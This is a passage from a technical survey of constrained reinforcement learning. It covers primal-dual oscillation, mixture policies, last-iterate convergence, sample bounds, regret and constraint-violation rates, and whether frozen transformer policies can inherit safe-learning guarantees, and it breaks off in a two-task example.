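| Price λ | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Policy | risky | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe | safe |
| Expected cost | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After iteration 10 the price is back at 0.7 and the cycle repeats. The average cost and average return over the cycle are both exactly 3. But the policy frozen at iteration 7 costs 10 in every episode, and the policy frozen at iteration 10 never earns any return. Smaller steps keep the price closer to 1 but don't stop the policy from jumping. During training, later iterations make up for earlier ones, but freezing the policy stops this at an arbitrary point.

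Many practical algorithms are *primal-dual*, meaning that they take a small gradient step to improve the policy before each change of $\lambda$, instead of solving for the best policy. In the example, $q$ then rises at a rate of $10(1 - \lambda)$ and $\lambda$ at a rate of $10(q - 0.3)$. Training therefore circles the solution, $q = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, without settling on it. With finite steps, it drifts outwards until $q$ or $\lambda$ reaches a limit. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) plots such an oscillation for a widely used primal-dual method on a problem that also has two actions.

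*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task. But no pair of Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the two constraints) makes this the only optimal policy. When both multipliers are 1, all policies are equally good, and at other values the optimal policy is to stay in one region or to avoid both as far as possible. Such ties are unavoidable whenever the best policy has to be random. With fixed multipliers, the problem always has a deterministic solution as well, so at least two different policies must be equally good at the optimal multipliers.

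When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on this task, the multiplier for one region crossed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept rising while the policy slowly relearned what to do, and this delay made the temporary violations larger.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object to guarantees that cover only an average over training, because the average can meet the limit while individual policies repeatedly exceed it. They also object to purely asymptotic theorems, which allow arbitrarily slow convergence and any amount of overshoot in finite time.

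### Saving a mixture

One remedy is to deploy the *mixture policy* that the theorem covers. It draws one of the saved policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The mixture is still a frozen policy because all its parameters are fixed. For standard primal-dual methods, Lu and colleagues cite guarantees that a uniform mixture of all training iterates comes within a small error $\epsilon$ of the best return and exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. In the example, a mixture of the ten policies in the table takes the risky action with probability 0.3.

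How often the operator draws a policy makes a large difference. If the operator draws once and uses that policy for all 50 episodes, the expected average cost is still 3, and the average constraint still holds because its expectation includes the draw. But in 30% of runs, every episode has a cost of 10. If the operator draws again before each episode, the realised average over 50 episodes has a standard deviation of only about 0.65 around 3. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures in safety-critical use because any one of the policies may violate the limit badly. They also point out that a developer has to store every intermediate network.

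In principle, a single policy can replace the mixture. Averaging the occupancy measures and dividing as before gives a policy with the same expected return and cost. Averaging the networks' parameters does not, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that finding a compact network for the average policy is itself a hard problem. A network trained to imitate the mixture's recorded actions would approximate the average policy, up to the imitation error.

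*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) presents an algorithm that returns a mixture of policies by design. It learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps. In each round it learns a policy for the current Lagrange multipliers, estimates that policy's cost from the same data, and adjusts the multipliers. It stops when the estimated primal-dual gap is small and returns the uniform mixture of all the policies learned so far.

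One study learned a mixture of policies from 5,000 recorded attempts at a frozen-lake task, an 8-by-8 grid with holes. The limit on the probability of stepping into a hole was 0.1, about three quarters of the rate in the recordings, and the mixture stayed within it in tests. In a car-racing game with raw images as input, about 94,000 recorded steps were enough to learn a mixture that met limits on both braking and distance from the centre of the lane, though it broke the braking limit in the first few rounds. These results show that mixtures can work with neural networks. Both tests used the same environments that had produced the data.

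The accompanying theorem guarantees only that the mixture approximately meets each limit with high probability. For users who want a single policy, Le and colleagues suggest choosing the best one by its estimated return and costs, but the theorem doesn't extend to that choice. In the one-step example, the safe policy is the only one in the table within the budget, so choosing it lowers the expected return from 3 to 0.

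### Keeping the price running after the freeze

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policy switch during deployment. They treat the multiplier $\lambda$ as part of the state and train one network $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \lambda)$ to act well at every value of $\lambda$ in a range, drawing values at random during training. After training, they freeze $\theta$ but keep updating $\lambda$ with the rule above, using the costs that the robot actually incurs. Because $\lambda$ reflects how much past costs exceeded the limit, it is a very short summary of the context, much like the multiplier that Kwon and colleagues add to their distilled policy.

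The theorem guarantees with probability one that the long-run average cost stays within the limit in a single run, not just on average over many runs. The long-run average reward is at most $\eta B^2 / 2$ below the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far the cost of any step can lie from its limit. These results require that a strictly feasible policy exists, that rewards are bounded, that cost estimates are unbiased, and that the network gives an exact best response at every value of the Lagrange multiplier.

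"Long-run" is a serious restriction for a run of $K$ episodes. Adding up the price updates gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_c(\tau_k) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta K},$$

so the average may exceed the budget by an amount that shrinks only with $\eta K$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start the price at zero. In the one-step example with $\eta = 0.1$, the robot then takes the risk in four of the first ten episodes, at an average cost of 4, and after 50 episodes the average is still 3.2. With $\eta = 0.01$, it takes the risk in all of the first 15 episodes and has an average cost of 5 after 50. A smaller step improves the guaranteed reward and lengthens the initial overspend. Starting the price at 1 would remove the excess at $K = 50$ with the larger step, but the developer would have to know the right price beforehand.

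In their own test, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required a simulated robot to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs met every requirement, but each lasted 200,000 steps, compared with 1,500 for a deployment run on the dark grid.

The method also relies on averaging over episodes. At $\lambda = 0$ the robot always takes the risk, so the first episode has an expected cost of 10 and breaks the per-episode constraint. The simple policy with $q = 0.3$ meets both constraints from the start.

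### Making the last policy the right one

If the last policy from training itself approached the optimum, a developer could freeze it and discard the rest. Proofs of *last-iterate convergence* show that it does for certain algorithms, and most of them work by removing the tie.

A common way to do so is to reward the policy for randomness. The algorithm adds $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to the return. In the one-step example the best response to a price is then unique:

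$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(1-\lambda)/\tau}} .$$

The probability of the risky action now falls smoothly as the Lagrange multiplier increases, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 as the multiplier passes 1. With $\tau = 1$ and a multiplier of about 1.085, the probability is exactly 0.3, so the right multiplier now identifies the right policy. In larger tasks the entropy bonus also moves the policy somewhat away from the best one, and the proofs require a smaller $\tau$ for higher accuracy.

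Ding and colleagues also regularise the multiplier $\lambda$ with a term that discourages high values. This damps the circling, but training then settles where the expected cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the policy in the example would settle at a cost of about 3.1. They therefore recommend a stricter limit during training, and show that if it is strict enough, the last policy does not violate the original limit. Their other algorithm needs no regularisation because it uses *optimistic* gradient steps, which counteract the circling by anticipating the next gradient.

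Lu and colleagues compare results up to 2026 by the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ in return and cost. Their comparison includes work by Ding and colleagues, Ying and colleagues (2022), and Müller and colleagues (2024). The following figures are for tasks whose states can be listed in a table, and they omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Evaluations for error $\epsilon$ | Must every state be a possible start? | Other conditions |
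|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^2$ | yes | inner loop |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | $1/\epsilon^6$ | yes | one constraint, restricted policies |
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | no | fixed time limit |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | $1/\epsilon^2$ | no | inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | no | good initial policy |

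An algorithm with an inner loop must solve a whole reinforcement learning problem accurately before each change to the Lagrange multiplier. Lu and colleagues replace the inner loop with a fixed number $n$ of policy updates and obtain a rate of $1/\epsilon^{2 + 3/2^n}$. The exponent is 3.5 with one update and about 2.4 with three. At the end, their dual-descent scheme computes a new policy for the final multiplier, and this is the policy to freeze.

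The condition on starting states requires a positive probability of starting in every state, so several older theorems don't apply even to the small dark-grid task, where the robot always starts at the centre. The work by Müller and colleagues covers episodes with a fixed time limit, which fits the deployment problem best, but it has by far the slowest rate. Reducing the error tenfold multiplies its bound by ten billion, compared with about 3,200 for the primal-dual method of Lu and colleagues. However, that method limits discounted cost, which may be a poor guide to undiscounted cost in long episodes.

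These rates are upper bounds, so an algorithm may do much better in practice. The optimistic method of Ding and colleagues has a far better theoretical rate, proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, but Lu and colleagues object that this rate depends on constants that may be arbitrarily large.

### How much data a guarantee needs

The algorithms so far could compute expected costs exactly. If the developer has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, the estimates will contain errors, and a policy with an estimated expected cost of 3 may have a true expected cost slightly above 3.

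HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, ask how many samples keep this error small. They assume a simulator that can try any action in any state. Their algorithm tries each state-action pair equally often and forms a set of models consistent with the results. It then chooses the policy with the best return among those whose predicted cost is within the budget under at least one model in the set. A set is necessary because there may be no policy that meets the budget under a single estimated model.

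With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the resulting policy has a return within $\epsilon$ of the best and a cost of at most $\delta + \epsilon$. This is the *relaxed* form of the constraint, which permits a small overspend. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $N$ constraints, the theorem asks for

$$\frac{S^2 A H^3}{\epsilon^2} \cdot 256\,\log\!\left(\frac{12\,SAH\,(N+2)}{\beta}\right)$$

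samples. Extra constraints add little, since $N$ appears only inside the logarithm. The other factors are less kind. For a known goal and obstacles on a 9-by-9 grid with four moves, 30 steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5\%$, the formula gives nearly 300 trillion samples. If moves always succeed, trying each of the 324 combinations of cell and move once would reveal the entire grid. The bound covers the worst possible task of a given size, and serves better as a guide to how the requirement grows than as a plan for collecting data.

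A *strict* guarantee doesn't allow the policy to exceed the cost limit $\delta$ at all. A natural way to obtain one is to run the same algorithm with a limit of $\delta - \epsilon$, so that an error of $\epsilon$ still leaves the true cost at or below $\delta$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the constraint in a similar way. The size of the drawback from tightening depends on the margin $\xi$.

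To see why, take the best policy $\pi^*$ and a policy $\bar\pi$ whose cost lies $\xi$ below the budget. Mixing in $\bar\pi$ with probability $\epsilon/\xi$ lowers the expected cost by at least $\epsilon$. The best return under the tighter budget is therefore lower by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\xi}\,\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)\big).$$

The factor multiplying $\epsilon$ is also Ding and colleagues' upper bound on the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the one-step example, this factor is $3/3 = 1$, and tightening the budget by 0.1 reduces the return by 0.1.

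Now suppose that the safest action has a cost of 2.9 and no reward, and that another action costs 3 and earns 5. The margin is 0.1, so the factor is $5/0.1 = 50$. Tightening the budget by 0.1 removes the entire return, and tightening it further leaves no permitted policy. To lose at most 0.5 of return from tightening, the developer must estimate costs to within 0.01, whereas within 0.5 would have been enough in the original example. Sample requirements grow with $1/\epsilon^2$, so this takes 2,500 times as much data. In general, when the margin $\xi$ is small and the gap in return between the two policies is fixed, a strict guarantee obtained this way requires data in proportion to $1/\xi^2$.

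Aggarwal and colleagues use a similar condition in their analysis of agents that keep learning. Their guarantee applies only when the margin exceeds a threshold that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of steps, so an agent with a tight budget needs more experience.

### What deep networks don't satisfy

Most of these theorems assume a table of states, or a policy that is linear in fixed features apart from a final normalising step. Neither assumption holds for a neural network that reads camera images. The sample bound depends on the number of states, which has no useful value for such a network. Even the broader convergence results in the comparison by Lu and colleagues depend on how well the policy class can approximate what the algorithm needs.

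Paternain and colleagues do extend their duality theorem to parametrised policies. If the network can imitate any policy to within a total error of $\varepsilon$ in its action probabilities at every state, the value of the dual problem falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\big(B_0 + \lambda B_1\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B_1$ bound the reward and the cost of one step and $\lambda$ is the optimal price for a slightly tighter limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the last fraction multiplies the error by 100, and a small margin can make $\lambda$ large.

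They concede that common networks don't meet the condition. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the network often outputs only the mean of a bell curve, sometimes with its variance. Such a network can't divide its choices between a sharp left and a sharp right around an obstacle, because a single bell curve centred between them also gives a high probability to driving straight on. A network that outputs a separate probability for each discrete action can represent $q = 0.3$.

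The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues also assumes that, for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best possible value of the Lagrangian. This has not been proved in general for deep reinforcement learning, and they cite the good performance of existing algorithms instead. Their experiment shows why the assumption matters. An agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. When they made groups of neighbouring cells share the same action probabilities, the gap widened, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful route.

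Guarantees for policies learned from recorded data need further assumptions. Le and colleagues assume that the recordings cover every situation the new policy may reach, and that the networks can represent every intermediate estimate of future cost exactly. They acknowledge that the error from an unsuitable network can't be estimated in general, so a developer can follow every step of the algorithm and still not know whether the theorem applies.

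Once the network is frozen, though, a developer can run it on the training task to estimate its expected episode cost, without these assumptions about how it was trained.

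## What can an agent guarantee across episodes if it keeps learning?

Suppose a developer tests a frozen memoryless policy on its training task and finds an expected episode cost of 3.1 against a budget of 3. The policy will exceed the budget by an average of 0.1 per episode, which adds up to 5 after 50 episodes and 100 after a thousand. An agent that keeps learning could detect the excess and correct it. Theorists have worked out how fast it can do so, and their results are the standard for judging freezing.

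In this setting, the task is fixed but unknown to the agent. Before each episode $k$, the agent uses its records of all earlier episodes to choose a policy $\pi_k$, which it follows until the episode ends.

### Regret and two kinds of violation

*Regret* is the total return that the agent loses by not following the best permitted policy $\pi^*$ from the start:

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

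For cost there are two totals. The *signed cumulative violation* lets underspending cancel overspending, and the *hard cumulative violation* counts only overspending:

$$V_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - \delta\big), \qquad V_K^{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - \delta\big).$$

Suppose the budget is 5 and four episodes have expected costs of 0, 10, 0 and 10. The signed violation is $-5 + 5 - 5 + 5 = 0$, and the hard violation is $5 + 5 = 10$. If the pattern continues, the signed violation never rises above zero, while the hard violation grows by 2.5 per episode on average.

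The signed violation corresponds to the average constraint. If theory guarantees $V_K \le C\sqrt{K}$ for some constant $C$, dividing by $K$ gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_c(\pi_k) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{C}{\sqrt{K}} .$$

With $C = 10$, the average is at most 1 over budget after 100 episodes and at most 0.1 over after 10,000, so the agent meets the average constraint approximately, and more closely the longer it runs. Most of these theorems hold with high probability over the whole learning run, so they also limit how many users get a run that exceeds the bound. However, the cost in these theorems is the expected cost of each chosen policy, and a single episode may cost more.

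Regret can also cancel across episodes, because a policy that exceeds the cost limit may earn more reward than the best policy within it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) points out that an agent can alternate between exceeding the limit and being too cautious, and have zero signed regret even though it is unsafe in every second episode.

A bound on the hard violation rules this out. If $V_K^{+} \le C\sqrt{K}$, at most $C\sqrt{K}/\epsilon$ of the first $K$ episodes can have an expected cost of $\delta + \epsilon$ or more. With $C = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this limit is 20% of the first 10,000 episodes and 2% of the first million.

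### Learning by optimism

An agent that always follows the policy with the best record so far may never try a better one. The usual remedy is *optimism*, which means the agent treats whatever it hasn't tried as if it were as good as the evidence allows. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) applies optimism to both reward and cost.

Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and averages the rewards, costs and next states it observed. It places a confidence interval around each average, with a width that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. It then takes the most favourable value in every interval, so actions it has rarely tried in a state appear to have high reward and low cost. It uses these values in the linear programme that applies when the task is known, runs the resulting policy for one episode and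 updates its counts.

The low cost estimates have a purpose. As long as the true values lie inside the intervals, the best permitted policy always looks permitted, so the agent can't exclude it by mistake. The drawback is that the agent overspends whenever an unfamiliar step turns out to cost more than it hoped. But each such visit narrows the interval, and the errors add up slowly:

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{K} .$$

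This is where the $\sqrt{K}$ in most of these results comes from. For their algorithms based on linear programming, Efroni and colleagues prove that regret and hard violation both grow no faster than

$$\sqrt{S\,\mathcal{N}\,H^4 K}$$

up to constants, logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $\mathcal{N}$ the number of transitions that can occur.

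On the dark grid, the leading term is too large for the bound to be useful in a deployment run of 50 episodes. With 81 cells, 30 steps and 324 possible transitions (four moves from each cell), the term equals $145{,}800\sqrt{K}$. An episode can exceed a budget of 2 by at most 28, so the bound becomes informative only after the robot has completed about 27 million episodes.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best return and at most $\epsilon$ over budget after about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. For the dark grid and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 875 million episodes. The rate matches a lower bound for unconstrained reinforcement learning, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest tasks of that size.

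The dark grid is much easier than the hardest such tasks because its moves follow simple rules and its obstacles are fixed. An agent that starts with this information can learn a cell's cost by stepping onto it once. The algorithms in these theorems start without it, but a network trained on thousands of grids may have it in its parameters. The bounds therefore don't rule out a good result from a frozen network in 50 episodes, but they show that such a result has to come mostly from what the network learned about similar tasks in training.

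### Ending the cancellation

The linear programme becomes impractical when there are many states, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse algorithms that penalise cost and adjust the penalty's weight between episodes. They could bound only the signed violation for these algorithms. They suspected that this was a limitation of the method rather than of their proof, because training with an adjustable penalty oscillates around the optimum, as in the one-step example with a safe and a risky action. They left open whether any such algorithm could have a bound on the hard violation.

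*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addressed this question with the first such bound for a method of this family, but its algorithm requires a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues then found an algorithm that requires less. It damps the swings by rewarding randomness in the policy and penalizing large Lagrange multipliers, and they prove that its regret and hard violation both grow no faster than $K^{0.93}$.

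This was a breakthrough because it showed that such a bound is possible, but the rate is slow. The bound on average violation per episode shrinks like $K^{-0.07}$, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when the bound on total violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

The difference appeared much sooner in simulation. Müller and colleagues generated a random task with five states, five actions and five steps, and made reward conflict with the constraint because the swings hardly appear otherwise. The undamped algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. Changing its step size made the swings faster or slower but no smaller. The damped version settled on a safe policy, but its settings were tuned by hand because those from the theorem would have taken too long to show a benefit.

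*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) restored the $\sqrt{K}$ rate without a linear programme. Its algorithm sets the penalty per unit of cost to zero if the optimistic estimate puts the latest policy within the limit, and to $(H+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. At the higher penalty, no policy can gain by exceeding the limit. However, the algorithm needs $\rho$ as an input, and someone facing an unknown task may have no way to find it.

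Even a bound on the hard violation allows the agent to exceed the cost limit somewhat, which is unavoidable without further knowledge. Müller and colleagues explain that an agent with no knowledge of an action can't tell that it is unsafe until it has tried it at least once.

### Pessimism and the known safe policy

An agent can give a better guarantee if it starts with a policy it knows to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a policy $\pi_0$ and its expected cost $c_0$, which is strictly below the budget. The agent is optimistic about reward and *pessimistic* about cost, meaning that it adds the uncertainty to its cost estimate, whereas Efroni and colleagues subtract it.

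At first, every policy's pessimistic cost estimate exceeds the budget, even that of $\pi_0$. The agent runs $\pi_0$ anyway, because it knows that policy's true cost, and collects data until the pessimistic estimate for $\pi_0$ falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $\delta$. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. Each episode narrows the intervals, so more policies qualify. With high probability, the true cost lies below the pessimistic estimate, so the agent stays within the budget in every episode, as the per-episode constraint requires.

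The agent has to be especially optimistic about reward here, because the best policy may fail the pessimistic test for a long time, and an agent with ordinary optimism could settle for a worse policy that already passes. Liu and colleagues therefore add a term proportional to $1/(\delta - c_0)$ to the reward bonus.

A related algorithm called S-OPS shows how the safe policy pays for exploration. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe its rule for trying a new policy whose cost is at most $w$ by the pessimistic estimate. If $w$ is above the budget, the agent follows the new policy with probability

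$$p = \frac{\delta - c_0}{w - c_0}$$

and otherwise follows the safe one. With a budget of 3, a safe policy that costs 1 and $w = 11$, the new policy runs in 20% of episodes. The expected cost is then at most $0.2 \times 11 + 0.8 \times 1 = 3$. The robot that searched for its goal with probability 1/3 followed the same rule.

If the safe policy costs 2.9 instead of 1, the new policy runs in only about 1.2% of episodes and the agent learns very slowly. The bounds on regret reflect this. For S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi prove a regret of order $\sqrt{K}/d$, where $d = \delta - c_0$ is the margin of the known safe policy. Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the safe policy to search for one with a wider margin, and stops when it has found at least half of the largest possible margin $\rho$. It then explores with the new policy as its fallback. Its regret is of order

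$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho} .$$

With $d = 0.1$, $\rho = 2$ and 10,000 episodes, the first bound gives 1,000 and the second 55, ignoring factors for the size of the task. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on $K$, $d$ and $\rho$ by more than logarithmic factors. Starting from a barely safe policy therefore causes an unavoidable but one-time loss.

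The assumption is harder to satisfy in some tasks than in others. A robot that can stand still at no cost has a safe policy on every grid, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option.

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows some policy achieves cost $c_0$ but not which one. This agent aims for a budget of $\delta - \epsilon_k$, where the reserve $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The reserves add up to order $\sqrt{K}$, enough to offset the errors from learning. The signed violation then stays below a constant however long the agent runs, and the average excess shrinks like $1/K$.

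This result is attractive for a user with an average constraint because it needs less prior knowledge and still brings the average towards the budget faster than $1/\sqrt{K}$. It guarantees little about early episodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent exceeds the budget at first, and their bound on the total excess grows with the fifth power of the episode length and the third power of the number of states, among other factors.

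For a single run that never ends, Aggarwal and colleagues present algorithms that achieve zero violation without starting from a known safe policy. This is possible because their violation is signed, so later costs below the limit offset earlier costs above it. They also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other whatever policy it follows, which excludes accidents that it can't recover from. These results are for problems whose states can be listed in a table. For policies with general parameters, such as neural networks, regret and violation in their analysis grow like $T^{4/5}$ over $T$ steps, so reducing the average excess tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps.

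The following table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the task. All results are for episodes on a fixed task with a finite number of states.

| Result | What the agent has to know | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programme | nothing about safe policies | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, hard |
| Efroni and colleagues, price on cost | that a strictly safe policy exists | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, signed |
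| Müller and colleagues | that a strictly safe policy exists | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$, hard |
| Stradi and colleagues | the largest margin $\rho$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, hard |
| Liu and colleagues, price on cost | the cost of some strictly safe policy | $\sqrt{K}$ | constant, signed |
| Liu and colleagues, linear programme | a strictly safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt{K}$ | none |
| Zuo and Stradi | a strictly safe policy and a limit on its cost | $\sqrt{K}$ | none |

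### Safe learning without a table of states

A robot with continuous positions and speeds never visits exactly the same state twice, so it can't count visits. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaces the counts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is.

Before the first episode, the agent samples many versions of the robot's dynamics from this model. In each episode it looks for the policy with the best predicted return whose cost stays below a slightly tightened budget in every sampled version. If the sample is large enough, at least one version is close to the real dynamics, so a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe on the real robot. After each episode the agent corrects the samples where they disagree with the new data.

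A second constraint makes the agent explore by requiring the chosen policy to pass through states where the model's uncertainty is still high enough. When no safe policy does so, the agent has nothing important left that it can learn safely, so it stops and outputs the policy with the highest predicted return.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs or returns keeps its expected cost within the budget. They also prove that the agent stops after a finite number of episodes with a return close to the best among policies that have some margin below the budget and that it can reach from its starting point through a continuous series of safe changes. Return may be low along the way, since the theorem doesn't bound cumulative regret. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do obtain a regret bound in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which also requires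 the agent to be safe in all episodes. Their agent uses a bonus for exploration in place of the second constraint.

The assumptions again include a safe start. Vignola and colleagues require a prior model of the dynamics with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that stays below the budget by a fixed margin under every dynamics the model allows. They also assume Gaussian noise and sufficiently smooth dynamics. The number of samples the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions and with the square of the limit on the model's error, although far fewer were enough in practice.

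In tests on two simulated balancing tasks, the agent stayed within its budget throughout training in all five repetitions. A version that checked safety only under the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also had a remote-controlled race car learn to drive around an obstacle, starting from recorded real drives. The car improved on the initial policy and kept its cost within the limit in three repetitions. This result supports the approach, but the theorem does not cover it because the car used a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process.

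The policy this agent returns doesn't change afterwards, so a developer could train the agent safely on the actual task and get a fixed policy with a guarantee on its expected cost. The guarantee covers only that task.

### Could a frozen network inherit the bound?

None of these theorems depends on where the agent stores what it has learned. A learning algorithm is a fixed rule from history to action, so a frozen network could in principle carry out Liu and colleagues' algorithm. The network's costs would then have the same distribution as the algorithm's, so the theorem would also hold for the network. But it is hard to show that a trained network actually carries out a suitable algorithm in its forward pass.

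In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) prove that transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many in-context policies, can approximate several learning algorithms with known regret bounds. One of these is UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for problems whose states can be listed in a table. They also prove that a transformer trained to predict an algorithm's actions learns to imitate it approximately. The error depends on the size of the network, the amount of training data, and how much the behaviour in the data differs from that of the algorithm.

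These theorems are about reward, but a simple argument extends the imitation step to cost. Suppose that after any history, the network's action probabilities differ from the algorithm's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the two then behave differently at some point with probability at most $KH\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, a whole run costs at most $KH$, so the average episode costs differ by at most

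$$\frac{KH \cdot KH\varepsilon}{K} = K H^2 \varepsilon .$$

For 50 episodes of 30 steps this is $45{,}000\,\varepsilon$. To keep the difference below 0.1, the network can depart from the algorithm at most about once in 450,000 steps, or once in 300 deployment runs. Most wrong moves do far less damage than the bound assumes, so a larger $\varepsilon$ may be acceptable in practice. But the bound gets worse as the run gets longer, while the imitated algorithm's guarantee gets better. Even if the algorithm guarantees zero violation, the network that imitates it could violate the limit slightly, unless the developer trained with a tighter budget to leave room for the error.

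Training error is also usually an average over many tasks and histories, so a network with a tiny average error may still depart from the algorithm much more often on one unusual grid.

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Blaser and colleagues construct a simplified transformer in which each layer performs one step of *temporal-difference learning*, which estimates the future return from a state by comparing successive predictions with the rewards in between. With costs in place of rewards, the same construction would estimate future cost. However, it only evaluates a given policy and does not show how the network should choose a better one or keep it within a budget.

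Neither of these papers includes a cost constraint, and there still seems to be no theorem showing that a trained, frozen network satisfies one by carrying out a safe learning algorithm, though parts of such a result seem easier to reach. One of Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms generalises UCB-VI to constrained tasks, but the network would have to solve a linear programme before every episode. The price-based algorithms need only ordinary planning and one adjustment of the price, so they may be easier for a network to represent, but most of them would give it only a bound on signed violation.

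Two requirements would remain even with perfect imitation. To have zero violation, the network would need a safe policy for the task at hand, and on an unfamiliar task its parameters and empty context might not contain one. For the average excess to shrink like $1/\sqrt{K}$, the network would also need to retain enough evidence to keep improving its cost estimates. The network that Moeini and colleagues trained for the dark grid has room in its context for only one deployment run of 50 episodes. In a longer run, the oldest steps would drop out, so the amount of evidence would stop growing and the estimates would stop improving.

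## What can be guaranteed on a task the policy was not trained on?

On an unfamiliar task, a guarantee has to hold before the robot knows which task it faces. A problem with two tasks and one step per episode can be solved completely, and the solution shows how much return the robot loses by not knowing the task.

### Two tasks that look the same

In each episode the robot goes left, goes right or waits. In task A, going left costs 10 and going right earns a reward of 1. In task B, going right costs 10 and going left earns 1. Waiting has no reward or cost. The robot can't observe which task it is in, and the task stays the same for $K = 10$ episodes. The budget $\delta = 1$ has to hold in both tasks. A robot that could observe its task would earn a total reward of 10 at no cost.

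A memoryless frozen policy goes left with probability $p_L$ and right with probability $p_R$ in every episode. Its expected episode cost is $10\,p_L$ in task A and $10\,p_R$ in task B, so neither probability can exceed 0.1. In each task it earns at most $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ over the whole run. It also never stops incurring cost, because it chooses with the same probabilities in every episode.

A policy with context needs to try only once. If it goes right and earns 1, it is in task A; if it pays 10, it is in task B. Either way it can take the rewarded side from then on. Let $l_k$ and $r_k$ be the probabilities, judged from the start of the run, that the first try comes in episode $k$ and goes left or right. Until that try the robot has seen only zeros, so these probabilities are the same in both tasks. The expected return in task A is then

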